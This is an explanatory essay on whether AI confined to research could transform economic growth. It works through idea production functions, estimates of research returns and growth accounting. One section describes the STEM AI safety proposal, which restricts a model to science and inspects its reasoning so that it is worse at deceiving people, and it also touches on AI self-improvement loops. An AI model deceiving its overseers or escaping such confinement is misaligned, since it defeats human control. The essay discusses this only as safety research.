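# Could automating research and development alone transform economic growth?

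## What does it mean to automate research and nothing else?

People in rich countries live far better than their great-grandparents did, largely because people kept finding better ways to make things. Some of those improvements came from laboratories and engineering departments. If artificial intelligence took over that work, new technology might arrive many times faster. Economists disagree about whether the economy would then grow many times faster too. An invention adds nothing to output until somebody finances it, gets it past a regulator, builds the plant and persuades customers to switch.

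A *research-only* AI performs research tasks, but nobody uses it to produce goods, manage firms, regulate or deploy inventions. This is a thought experiment, since an AI that could run a cancer laboratory could presumably also run many offices. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett likewise expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do the whole job of a researcher. The case is still useful because it isolates one channel from AI to growth, and because law or deliberate policy could keep the real world fairly close to it. No economy has ever run the experiment, so the answer depends on quantities that economists have measured badly, such as how much extra technology extra research produces and how much the work that people still do would slow everything else.

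### Three versions of research-only AI

Research includes thinking up a hypothesis and also washing the glassware, so a lot depends on how much of it the AI takes.

In the *thinking-only* version, the AI reads the literature, proposes hypotheses, designs experiments, writes code and interprets results, while people do the bench work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes something close to this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). His "virtual biologist" has no body and either controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, as a professor directs graduate students.

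An AI that could only think would cover part of a medical scientist's job. Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks that O*NET, an American occupational survey, lists for medical scientists, and guessed that six of them need only abstract reasoning. Those six included just one of the five most important tasks. They excluded physical tasks such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely, but also "plan and direct studies", which Amodei's virtual biologist would do routinely. Their count therefore probably understates what a thinking-only AI could take over. People would still have to do the bench work, though, and the number trained to do it is limited.

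In the *full* version, robots do the laboratory work as well, and no step inside research waits for a person. It does still wait for nature. Amodei points out that cells and animals run at a fixed speed and that many experiments have to come one after another. He adds that particle physicists already have more theories than data, and that greater intelligence might not help them much except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. (Whether building an accelerator counts as research or as construction is a real ambiguity in the thought experiment. Someone who calls it construction leaves it to people, and gets slower physics.)

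In the version *without self-improvement*, AI does all research except research on AI and computer chips. The exclusion matters because AI research is the one field that produces more and better researchers, who could then improve AI further in a feedback loop. In the extreme case, a "software-only singularity", AI keeps improving its own software on a fixed stock of computers. Erdil and Barnett think this is unlikely, since AI research also needs computing power for experiments, but they do not rule it out. Excluding AI and chip research removes the feedback loop, so the supply of artificial researchers depends on how many computers of existing designs people choose to build. A slower loop remains, because a richer economy can afford more computers to run more artificial researchers.

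A result about one version of research automation may not hold for another. A growth model in which research effort expands without any human limit describes, at best, the full automation of research. An estimate of how much a shortage of laboratory workers slows discovery applies only when the thinking alone is automated.

### The vocabulary of growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and economic growth is its yearly percentage rise after inflation. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts growth in American output per person at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. Total output grew faster because the population also grew. At 2% a year, output per person doubles every 35 years and increases about twentyfold over 150 years. Electrification and the computer both arrived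 during that period, but neither permanently changed the growth rate.

Economists split this growth into parts. Output per hour of work, or *labour productivity*, can rise through *capital deepening*, which means workers have more equipment, as when a road crew gets a second digger. Labour productivity can also rise because the same workers produce more with the same equipment. This is growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP), or output per unit of combined labour and capital. TFP, written $A$, is the usual measure of the level of technology.

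Combining labour and capital into one unit requires weights. The usual choice is each one's share of national income. The *labour share*, the part that goes to workers as pay, is around 60% in the United States, which leaves about 40% for the owners of capital. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, this gives a simple sum:

$$\text{growth of output per hour} \approx \text{growth of } A + 0.4 \times \text{growth of capital per hour}$$

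Erdil and Barnett cite official American figures for 1988 to 2022. Labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year and TFP about 0.8%, while capital deepening supplied roughly half of the 1.9%. (A more educated and experienced workforce accounts for most of the small remainder.)

The 0.8% includes more than the contribution of science. Statisticians calculate TFP as whatever is left after they subtract the contributions of labour and capital, so it also contains better management, skills that workers pick up on the job, and the spread of methods that others invented long ago. A research-only AI would raise only the part of $A$ that research can affect. *Broad automation*, the use of AI across production and services as well as research, would also add directly to labour, the input with the 60% weight.

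The last term is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input or product replaces another. If the price of one falls by 1% relative to the other, the elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase how much of it they buy relative to the other. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives taxis and the London Underground as an example of high elasticity, because many travellers would switch from the train if driverless cars made taxis cheap. Its example of low elasticity is a cotton mill that automates its weaving but ships no more cloth than before, because its packaging machine is already running at full capacity.

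If the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is one or more, output can keep rising as one input grows, even if the other never does. Below one, output has a ceiling. Erdil and Barnett quote an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If capital earns 40% of income at the start, the standard formula then implies that unlimited machinery with the same workers could raise output to at most about 3.3 times its original level. Economists call the input that stays scarce a *bottleneck* or *weak link*.

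### Two meanings of explosive growth

"Explosive growth" often just means very fast growth, but the threshold varies. Inference Magazine sets it at 20% a year, and many writers use 30%. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defines "transformative AI" as AI that drives world output to grow at about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. *Transformative growth* is a lasting rise to about ten times today's rate, whatever happens to the rate afterwards. At a steady 30%, output doubles about every two and a half years and grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade.

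In formal growth theory, the phrase instead means that the growth rate keeps rising without limit. In the most dramatic cases, the model reaches infinite output at a finite date. For example, if the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy and starts at 2% a year, then after 25 years output has doubled and growth is 4%. After 45 years, output is ten times its starting level and growth is 20%. In year 50, output is infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation must stop describing the world at some point before then.

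The two meanings come apart in both directions. The toy economy is formally explosive from its first day, yet for a generation nobody living in it would notice much. An economy that jumped to 30% and stayed there would astonish everyone, and it would not be explosive in the formal sense at all. Growth can also speed up a great deal and meet neither definition. Inference Magazine forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points a year in the near future, probably towards the lower end, and describes this as quick by historical standards but not explosive. (That forecast comes from automating office work across the economy, so it is no guide to what research alone would do.)

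### Who expects research to be the main channel

The heads of the leading AI companies talk about research more than about anything else. Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He says he is less confident about economic growth than about invention, because people constrain the economy in so many ways. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, and he credits only half of that to the spread of AI-accelerated technology. He is bolder in his 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he says that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible. He does not limit that figure to poor countries, and he lists manufacturing, supply chains and finance alongside scientific research as sources of the growth.

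Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, comes closer to the view that AI's benefits will come purely through research. Manyika and Hassabis (2026) call the use of AI to accelerate science "a defining goal for both of us", and Hassabis told Fortune (2026) to expect a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years. In a July 2026 post quoted in Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026), he predicted that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. The benefits he names there are new drugs, clean energy and advanced materials, which all come from research.

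Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "scientific progress is the biggest driver of overall progress" and imagines AI doing a decade's research in a year, or in a month. A few months earlier, in *Three Observations*, he suggested that faster science "may surpass everything else" AI does. But he also describes robots that mine ore, drive trucks and build more robots, which is broad automation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since argued that economists should expect rapid change because AI has begun to work at the frontier of science. He made the argument in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026, which he printed in *Import AI 477* (2026).

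William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue more fully for the technological half of the claim. They say that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI systems' total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humans'. Once AI labour rivals human labour, total research effort should surge, and they think a century's worth of technological progress would probably follow in under ten years. They expect the surge to be uneven, with much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development and other fields that need slow or costly experiments.

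If they are right, and if advances in technology still raise output as much as they do now, the economy would fit a century of growth into ten years. A century of growth at 2% a year multiplies output about sevenfold. Doing that in ten years would mean growth of about 22% a year, which is transformative by the definition above. Doubters dispute one or the other of these two assumptions.

Erdil and Barnett, the most direct critics of the idea that automating research would transform growth, accept that an AI that automated all research and nothing else would likely add "at least a few percentage points" to yearly growth. But they argue that most of AI's value lies outside research, which they estimate produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. A few extra points would be a large increase by historical standards, but far short of transformative growth.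 Three points would take American growth from 2% to 5%, doubling output every 14 years, whereas 22% growth would double it every three and a half.

In a model by Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, the research tasks that AI does not speed up limit what the others can contribute. Charles Jones, who looks at the whole economy, thinks faster growth is "distinctly possible", but only once automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. If only research is automated, many of those links remain human.

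### Why the question matters for AI safety

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe would confine it to science. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes one called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to check that its reasoning stayed within those subjects. A model that has learned little about people should be much worse at deceiving them. Hubinger calls the system's ability to compete with unrestricted AI "perhaps one of the biggest sticking points", but then largely withdraws the objection. He argues that solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring "huge economic boons" that might easily exceed those from any other kind of advanced AI, so STEM AI might be a perfectly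 acceptable substitute for someone who wants AI for those benefits. He gives no growth estimate, and the benefits would depend on how well discoveries could be turned into output. If research alone could transform growth, a society could restrict AI to research and give up little. But firms and governments would have a continuing reason to use AI elsewhere if production or regulation held growth back. Hubinger also warns that even a successful STEM AI could be dangerous, because it could not help make other AI systems safe, while the technology it produced might make them much easier to build.

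## How does research become economic growth?

Economists connect research to growth in two steps. Research improves technology, and better technology lets the same workers and machines produce more. Each step has a standard equation, and together the equations imply that a single jump in the amount of research, even a tenfold one, does not make growth permanently faster.

### Why a recipe differs from an oven

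A firm that wants to bake twice as much bread can build a second bakery with its own ovens and bakers. It does not have to invent the recipe again, because both bakeries can use the same one at once. Economists call the recipe *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anybody else. Ovens and bakers' time are rival.

The usual equation for output reflects this difference:

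$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is technology, $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour. The exponent $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, about 0.4, and $1-\alpha$ is labour's share. Doubling capital and labour doubles output even if technology doesn't change, as with the two bakeries. Doubling $A$ as well quadruples output.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains that lasting growth depends on that extra gain. A country can reinvest part of each year's output as capital, but capital alone has diminishing returns (a baker gains little from a fifth oven). To keep growing at the same rate, the country would have to reinvest a growing share of its output. Improvements in technology keep new capital worth buying.

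Non-rivalry is also why growth models use total research rather than research per person. A better battery design is as useful to each of 300 million people as it would be to each of 3 million.

### The idea production function

Charles Jones introduced the equation that most economists now use for the research step in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is how much technology rises in a year. $R$ is research input, which economists usually measure as the number of researchers, or as research spending divided by a researcher's wage. The constant $\theta$ converts units of research into units of technology, and the two exponents are the more interesting parameters.

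The first exponent, $\lambda$, measures how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. If $\lambda$ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If $\lambda$ is below one, some researchers duplicate each other's work, as when two laboratories look for the same molecule and the second to find it adds nothing. With $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, and doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

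The role of $\beta$ is clearer after dividing both sides by $A$, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, a given research effort produces the same growth rate in technology whatever the level of technology. If $\beta$ is positive, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Each time technology doubles, the growth rate from the same research effort is divided by $2^{\beta}$, which halves it when $\beta = 1$ and cuts it to less than an eighth when $\beta = 3.1$.

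Two opposite forces lie behind $\beta$, and Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use the traditional names for them. Researchers stand "on the shoulders of giants", so that old discoveries help with new ones, but they are also "fishing out" a pond from which earlier researchers have taken the easiest catch. When $\beta$ lies between zero and one, old ideas do help, though not enough to keep percentage growth steady. Above one, fishing out wins, and the same researchers add less to technology each year even in absolute terms. (Many papers write the exponent $1-\beta$ as $\phi$.)

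### Romer's and Jones's disagreement

Paul Romer's 1990 model, which helped to found the modern theory, is the special case with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, *Estimating Idea Production*). The growth rate of technology is then $\theta R$. A fixed number of researchers sustains the same percentage growth for ever, and ten times as many sustain ten times that rate. If Romer's model were right, AI that automated only research could easily transform economic growth.

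Jones objected that the historical record contradicts this. By Ekerdt and Wu's count, the number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017. Under Romer's equation, TFP growth would have risen just as much, but it stayed about the same. Jones therefore let $\beta$ be positive, so that a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth and only a growing number can hold the growth rate steady.

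In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on population growth. A country can raise the share of its workforce in research only up to 100%, and once that share stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Ekerdt and Wu illustrate how much the growth rate then depends on $\beta$. With population growing at 1% a year, income per person grows at 0.33% a year if $\beta = 3$ and at 2% if $\beta = 0.5$. Artificial researchers would break the link with population because their number depends on computers, not births.

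### From growing research to growing output

The long-run growth rate takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose research input grows at a steady rate $g_R$ and technology at a steady rate $g_A$. In the equation for the growth rate, the right side must then stay constant, so $R^{\lambda}$ has to rise exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$:

$$\lambda g_R = \beta g_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_R = r\,g_R$$

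The ratio $r$ is the *returns to research*, the percentage by which a lasting 1% rise in research input eventually raises technology. The growth rate of technology tends towards $r\,g_R$. If technology grows faster than this, ideas become harder to find more quickly than research input rises, so growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the extra research more than offsets the added difficulty and growth picks up.

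The remaining step goes from technology to output. Output per worker grows at $g_A$ plus $\alpha$ times the growth of capital per worker. In the long run, a country that invests a constant fraction of its output has capital growing in line with output, so

$$g_y = g_A + \alpha g_y \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

where $g_y$ is the growth of output per person. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give this formula and attribute the extra growth to a multiplier from capital accumulation. With a labour share of 0.6, technology that improves by 1% eventually raises output per person by about 1.7%. The additional 0.7% arrives slowly, as firms build the machines and premises that the better technology has made worth having. Putting the two results together gives

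$$g_y = \frac{r \times g_R}{\text{labour share}}$$

This treats all of $A$ as the product of research, which flatters research.

### The estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of $r$. The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For the American economy as a whole, the paper uses TFP growth. It counts researchers by dividing total investment in intellectual property, such as research and software, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This "effective" number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has been flat or falling.

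They repeated the exercise for computer chips, crop yields, medical research and individual firms, and found research productivity falling sharply "everywhere we look". Chips are the most famous case. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

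Chip research became much harder, but the corresponding value of $\beta$ for chips is still only about 0.2 because chip density rose so much. Over the roughly 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of density therefore required about a fifth of a doubling in research effort.

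For the whole economy, the estimate is 3.1 under the assumption that $\lambda = 1$, so $r = 1/3.1$, or about 0.32. A lasting 1% increase in research would therefore eventually raise TFP by about 0.32%. The same calculation for chips gives a 5% increase in density.

A chip with twice as many transistors is not worth twice as much to its buyers, so chip research is not necessarily fifteen times more rewarding than research in general. If a chip's value rose with the square root of its density, for instance, $\beta$ would be 0.4 measured by value instead of 0.2 measured by density. The meaning of $\beta$ depends on what $A$ measures, and for economic growth the relevant $A$ is TFP.

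### How firm is the figure of 0.32?

Erdil and colleagues used the same American series for 1948 to 2014. TFP grew by an average of 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the simple ratio of the two gives an $r$ of 0.27, close to the published figure.

$\lambda$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate separately because research and technology both grew at fairly steady rates, and the correlation between them is 0.974. Very different pairs of exponents with the same ratio therefore fit equally well, such as $\lambda = 1$ with $\beta = 3.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ with $\beta = 1.55$. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 annual observations provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

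They also fitted a version of the equation that allows for random shocks. Their best estimates were 5.4 for $\beta$ and 1.3 for $\lambda$, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. At the usual 5% level, they could not reject the possibility that $\lambda$ is zero, meaning that measured research has no effect on TFP. They concluded that the data alone give no particular support to the idea that more researchers drove American productivity growth. If economists are to believe it, "we must believe it for independent reasons."

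It is reasonable to assume that $\lambda$ is positive, because inventions like the transistor come from research and a test with so little information could easily miss a real effect. When Erdil and colleagues consider only positive values of $\lambda$, the estimate of the ratio $r$ becomes fairly precise again, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. So the data constrain $r$ reasonably well, provided that Jones's equation is right and the two series measure what they are supposed to measure.

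That second proviso matters a lot. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light but could not assemble a research series covering generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Ekerdt and Wu note that Walmart and some other companies that have grown rapidly report no research and development. If true research input grew more slowly than measured input, ideas have not become as hard to find as the estimate implies.

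Studies using other data and methods have produced widely varying estimates. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates, several of them from equations for patents, in which the exponent on research input runs from 0.10 to 0.85. The exponent on existing knowledge, $1-\beta$, runs from 0.02 to 1.44, so $\beta$ runs from 0.98 down to −0.44. A negative $\beta$ would mean that ideas are getting *easier* to find. Ekerdt and Wu cite one study, based on the resettlement of people expelled to Germany after the Second World War, that implies a $\beta$ of 0.12, and an earlier paper by Jones that considers values as high as 20. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as technology, since a stock of patents is not the same as TFP. Even so, it would be overconfident to treat 0.32 as a firmly established value.

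### Harder ideas or weaker researchers?

Falling research productivity might also reflect a change in who does research. The share of American workers in research rose from 0.6% in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. If the most talented people were largely in research already, the newcomers would have been less productive on average, and output per researcher would have fallen even if ideas had not become harder to find.

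Ekerdt and Wu estimate the size of this effect from earnings. Surveys that follow the same graduates over time show that people who left research for other work earned less than those who stayed. If those who left are typical of people on the borderline between the two careers, borderline researchers are less able than the average researcher. From this and the widening spread of researchers' pay, Ekerdt and Wu infer that average ability in research fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because far more people went to college.

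Dividing research spending by average wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, does not correct for a fall in researchers' average ability. If average ability falls, average pay falls relative to the price of a given amount of talent, so the division effectively measures the number of researchers. When research is measured that way, Ekerdt and Wu's data imply a $\beta$ of 1.8. Allowing for ability raises the long-run growth rate in Jones's model by a factor of 1.85, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about one and therefore an $r$ of about one.

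Earnings are an indirect measure of research talent. The surveys that follow individuals began only in the 1990s, so the figures for earlier decades depend on an assumption about how ability is distributed. Patent records also suggest that newer researchers are less talented on average. In a July 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu find that inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that the newer inventors may be less experienced rather than less talented, partly because people must now learn more before they can contribute.

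For research-only AI, the estimate that allows for ability is probably the better guide, because the thousandth copy of an AI system is as capable as the first, so adding copies would not lower average ability. However, identical copies might well repeat each other's work more often than people do, because they think alike. This would show up as a low $\lambda$.

A newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), questions whether ideas are getting harder to find at all. It followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input have gone up. Firms whose patenting grows faster still see faster growth in labour productivity, and that relationship has been fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined. This would be good news for automated research, because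 it suggests that research still raises productivity and that growth slowed for other reasons. However, firms may file more patents because the law or their own strategy has changed, so a rising count is weaker evidence about ideas than it first appears.

### Two worked examples

The next two examples apply the formulas above, with $r = 0.32$ and a labour share of 0.6. They assume that every improvement in technology reaches production immediately, which is optimistic.

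**Research input rises tenfold and stays there.** In this scenario, output per person initially grows at 2% a year, which requires TFP growth of 1.2% and research input growth of 3.75%. AI then raises research input to ten times its old path and holds it at that multiple, so it keeps growing at 3.75% from the higher base. TFP eventually settles at $10^{0.32} \approx 2.1$ times its old path, and output per person at $2.1^{1/0.6} \approx 3.4$ times.

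The final levels depend only on $r$, but the speed of the change depends on the individual values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which cannot be determined from the historical data. The table shows two pairs of values with the same ratio.

| Years after the jump | TFP growth, $\lambda = 1$ | TFP relative to old path, $\lambda = 1$ | TFP growth, $\lambda = 0.5$ | TFP relative to old path, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
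|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 1.00 | 3.8% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 1.35 | 3.2% | 1.12 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 1.53 | 2.8% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 1.75 | 2.3% | 1.39 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 1.99 | 1.6% | 1.71 |
| Long run | 1.2% | 2.09 | 1.2% | 2.09 |

With no duplication, TFP growth jumps to ten times its old rate, then falls by more than half within five years as researchers use up the easier discoveries. With heavy duplication, growth barely jumps but stays moderately faster for a long time. In both cases, output per person eventually gains the equivalent of about 60 years of ordinary progress, and then grows at 2% again.

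A hundredfold increase would follow the same pattern and leave output per person nearly 12 times above its old path. As long as $\beta$ is positive, a one-off increase in researchers, however large, raises the *level* of output. Only research that keeps growing faster than before can raise the growth *rate* for good.

**Output grows at 30% a year with a constant population.** Working backwards, output per person has to rise by a factor of 1.30 each year, which requires technology to rise by $1.30^{0.6} \approx 1.17$, or 17%. Research input must then rise by

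$$1.30^{\,0.6/0.32} \approx 1.64$$

or about 64% a year. (The formula for growth rates gives 56%, because it assumes continuous compounding.) At that pace research input doubles every 17 months and is nearly 140 times larger after a decade. It cannot level off there either, because growth would begin to fade as it did in the first example.

Universities could not train people fast enough to raise the growth of research effort from under 5% a year to 64%. Computing power can grow faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. However, research effort may not grow as fast as the computing power used for training, and that trend may not last, since it began from a small base.

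The growth in research input needed for 30% economic growth is also very sensitive to $r$. At the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues found, research input would have to grow by 88% a year. If $r$ is one, roughly what Ekerdt and Wu's adjustment implies, 17% would be enough. Research input would then grow more slowly than the economy, which could pay for it out of a shrinking share of output. At 0.32, research input has to grow faster than the economy, so steady 30% growth would need either an ever larger share of output or research that keeps getting cheaper. AI could make research cheaper by improving itself. In the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth turns explosive if such feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

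## How much of past growth came from research?

The estimate that a lasting 1% rise in research raises total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.32% depends on attributing all the growth in American TFP to research. Erdil and Barnett call that assumption "unsupported". Using official growth statistics, they attribute about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity to research.

### The growth-accounting argument

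Growth accounting divides the growth of output per hour among its sources. Erdil and Barnett begin with research funded by private firms, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American TFP between 1988 and 2022. Public money pays for only about a quarter of American research, but the benefits of that research probably spread more widely than those of private research. For its contribution, Erdil and Barnett rely on Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), which at the time attributed about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points a year, to public research.

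All research together contributed 0.4 percentage points a year, half of the 0.8% growth in total factor productivity (TFP) and about 20% of the 1.9% growth in labour productivity.

Erdil and Barnett find a similar pattern in spending. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research, and they estimate that capital deepening contributed five times as much to productivity growth as private research did. The ratio of spending should match the ratio of contributions if investors put their money where it earns the most and returns diminish equally fast in both uses.

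Erdil and Barnett also compare the effects of 1% more labour and 1% more research. The extra labour raises output by about 0.6%. They think the extra research probably raises it by about a fifth as much, and point out that even the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply only around 0.3%. Erdil and Barnett argue that the most valuable thing to automate is whatever the economy pays most for, and employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

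All this supports their claim that research would not be the most valuable use of AI. They also claim that AI confined to research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. The two claims are consistent because AI used in every industry could add far more.

### What the official estimate measures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not observe the contribution of private research directly. It calculates the contribution from a formula, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) sets out:

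$$\text{contribution to growth} = \rho \times \frac{\Delta R}{Y}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the year's increase in the stock of research (the accumulated value of past spending, after depreciation), $Y$ is the previous year's output, and $\rho$ is the rate of return. The Bureau assumes a return of 30%, based on studies of firms, industries and individual research projects. If the true return were 60%, the 0.2 points would become 0.4.

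This makes the match with spending less impressive. The Bureau gets its number by multiplying research investment by a fixed return, so the number must be small if research investment is small.

The formula also covers only *spillovers*, the benefits that go to firms other than the one that paid for the research. If a drug company's discovery helps a rival develop a better drug, the rival's gain is a spillover. The first company's own earnings from the research appear elsewhere in the accounts, under capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts their contribution at 0.1 points a year from 1987 to 2024. Erdil and Barnett leave this contribution out of their total for research. Adding it brings the total to 0.5 points, or about 26% of productivity growth.

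The Bureau attributes much less growth to public research than Erdil and Barnett do. *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2018) credits it with only 0.05 points a year between 1987 and 2016, assuming a return of 10%. The Bureau explains in the 2012 note that much public research has little commercial purpose, or improves things that output does not measure. It also describes a study of 16 rich countries that found public research at least as productive as private research, but it was reluctant to rely on a single study and chose the lower return.

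### Testing the return on public research

Governments often raise research budgets when other things are changing too, so simply comparing budgets with productivity could mislead. Fieldhouse and Mertens examined all the significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five major federal agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They selected the changes whose motives seemed unrelated to other influences on productivity, and followed TFP for 15 years after each one.

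When an increase in the non-defence budget raised the government's stock of research by 1%, TFP eventually rose by about 0.2%. The effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Some of it came from roads, schools and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the same period. After removing the estimated effect of infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens were left with 0.11%, with a confidence interval of 0.09% to 0.15%. That implies a return of 140% to 210% a year, so an extra dollar in the stock of non-defence research raises annual output by between $1.40 and $2.10. (Their research stock depreciates faster than the Bureau's, so the returns are not strictly comparable, but the gap with 10% is enormous.)

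They have since revised their estimate of public research's share of TFP growth down from a quarter to a fifth. This makes little difference to Erdil and Barnett, who used a contribution of 0.2 points a year, because the new estimate for the two periods from 1990 to 2021 is 0.19. The one-fifth share is an average since the Second World War. Public research contributed 0.48 points a year between 1947 and 1969, when it was growing quickly.

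Much of the precision comes from the early space race. If Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out the late 1950s and early 1960s, the results are only marginally statistically significant. They also found no reliable effect from defence research, which is about half of the government's research stock, so they counted its contribution as zero. That may be too low. The Bureau's 2012 note mentions military support for developing the computer and the Defense Department's part in creating the internet, and 15 years may be too short to detect benefits like those.

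### Capital that follows technology

Erdil and Barnett count research and capital deepening separately, but firms buy much of their new capital because technology has improved. The Bureau acknowledges in its 2012 note that growth accounting attributes the gains from such capital entirely to the investment, rather than to the technical progress that led to it.

In the standard growth model, dividing research's 0.4 percentage points by the labour share of 0.6 also counts this extra capital. This raises research's contribution to 0.67 points, or 35% of productivity growth.

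The American figures fit this model well. TFP growth of 0.8 points and the 0.3 points that the Bureau credits to a more skilled workforce add up to 1.1. Dividing by 0.6 gives predicted labour productivity growth of 1.8% a year, close to the actual 1.9%. So nearly all the capital deepening since 1988 could be a response to better technology and a more skilled workforce.

| What the count includes | Points a year | Share of productivity growth |
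|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett's total for research | 0.4 | 21% |
| The same, plus firms' own returns on their research | 0.5 | 26% |
| Erdil and Barnett's total, plus the capital that follows | 0.67 | 35% |
| Both additions | about 0.8 | about 42% |
| All TFP growth, plus the capital that follows | 1.33 | 70% |

The last row shows the result of attributing every improvement in TFP to research, as Bloom and colleagues do in their estimates. Erdil and Barnett are surely right to reply that TFP varies across countries and periods for many reasons besides research.

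This correction raises the elasticities for research and labour by the same factor, because extra workers, human or artificial, also make new capital worth buying. Labour's elasticity therefore remains at least twice as large as that of research.

### Research that the statistics miss

American accounts leave out foreign research, although American firms use foreign inventions all the time. The omission matters if AI does research everywhere, because foreign research would speed up too.

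The delay between research and growth also makes research's contribution harder to measure. Some of the growth after 1988 must have come from research in the 1960s, and the effects of recent research have yet to appear. Growth accountants allow for delays when they calculate research stocks, but they have to guess how long the delays are.

Research's share may be higher still because of errors in price statistics. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, which reviewed American consumer prices, estimated that official inflation was too high by about 0.6 percentage points a year because it missed new and improved goods. This error makes measured growth too low. If all the missing growth came from research, its share on Erdil and Barnett's count would rise from 21% to 40%. That is an extreme case, and statisticians have since fixed some of the problem.

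Informal invention is harder to classify. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, productivity rose for years without any formal investment, apparently because workers became better at their jobs. In a 2016 survey of firms in 28 countries, formal research made up only 55% of spending on innovation, and most of the rest went on equipment, machinery and software. A broad definition of research would include some of this activity, but an AI confined to research would miss the discoveries that workers make while doing their jobs.

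### A small share and a high return

Both of those examples come from Jones and Summers (2022), *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*. They ask what would happen if a country stopped all innovation for one year and then carried on exactly as before. It would save a year's research spending, about 2.7% of American GDP. Every later improvement would arrive a year late, so income per person would be about 1.8% lower in every future year.

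With a discount rate of 5%, a permanent gain of 1.8% is worth $0.018/0.05 = 0.36$ of a year's GDP. Dividing by the cost gives

$$\frac{0.018/0.05}{0.027} \approx 13.3$$

so each dollar of research returns $13.30 to society. As an annual rate of return, that is 67%.

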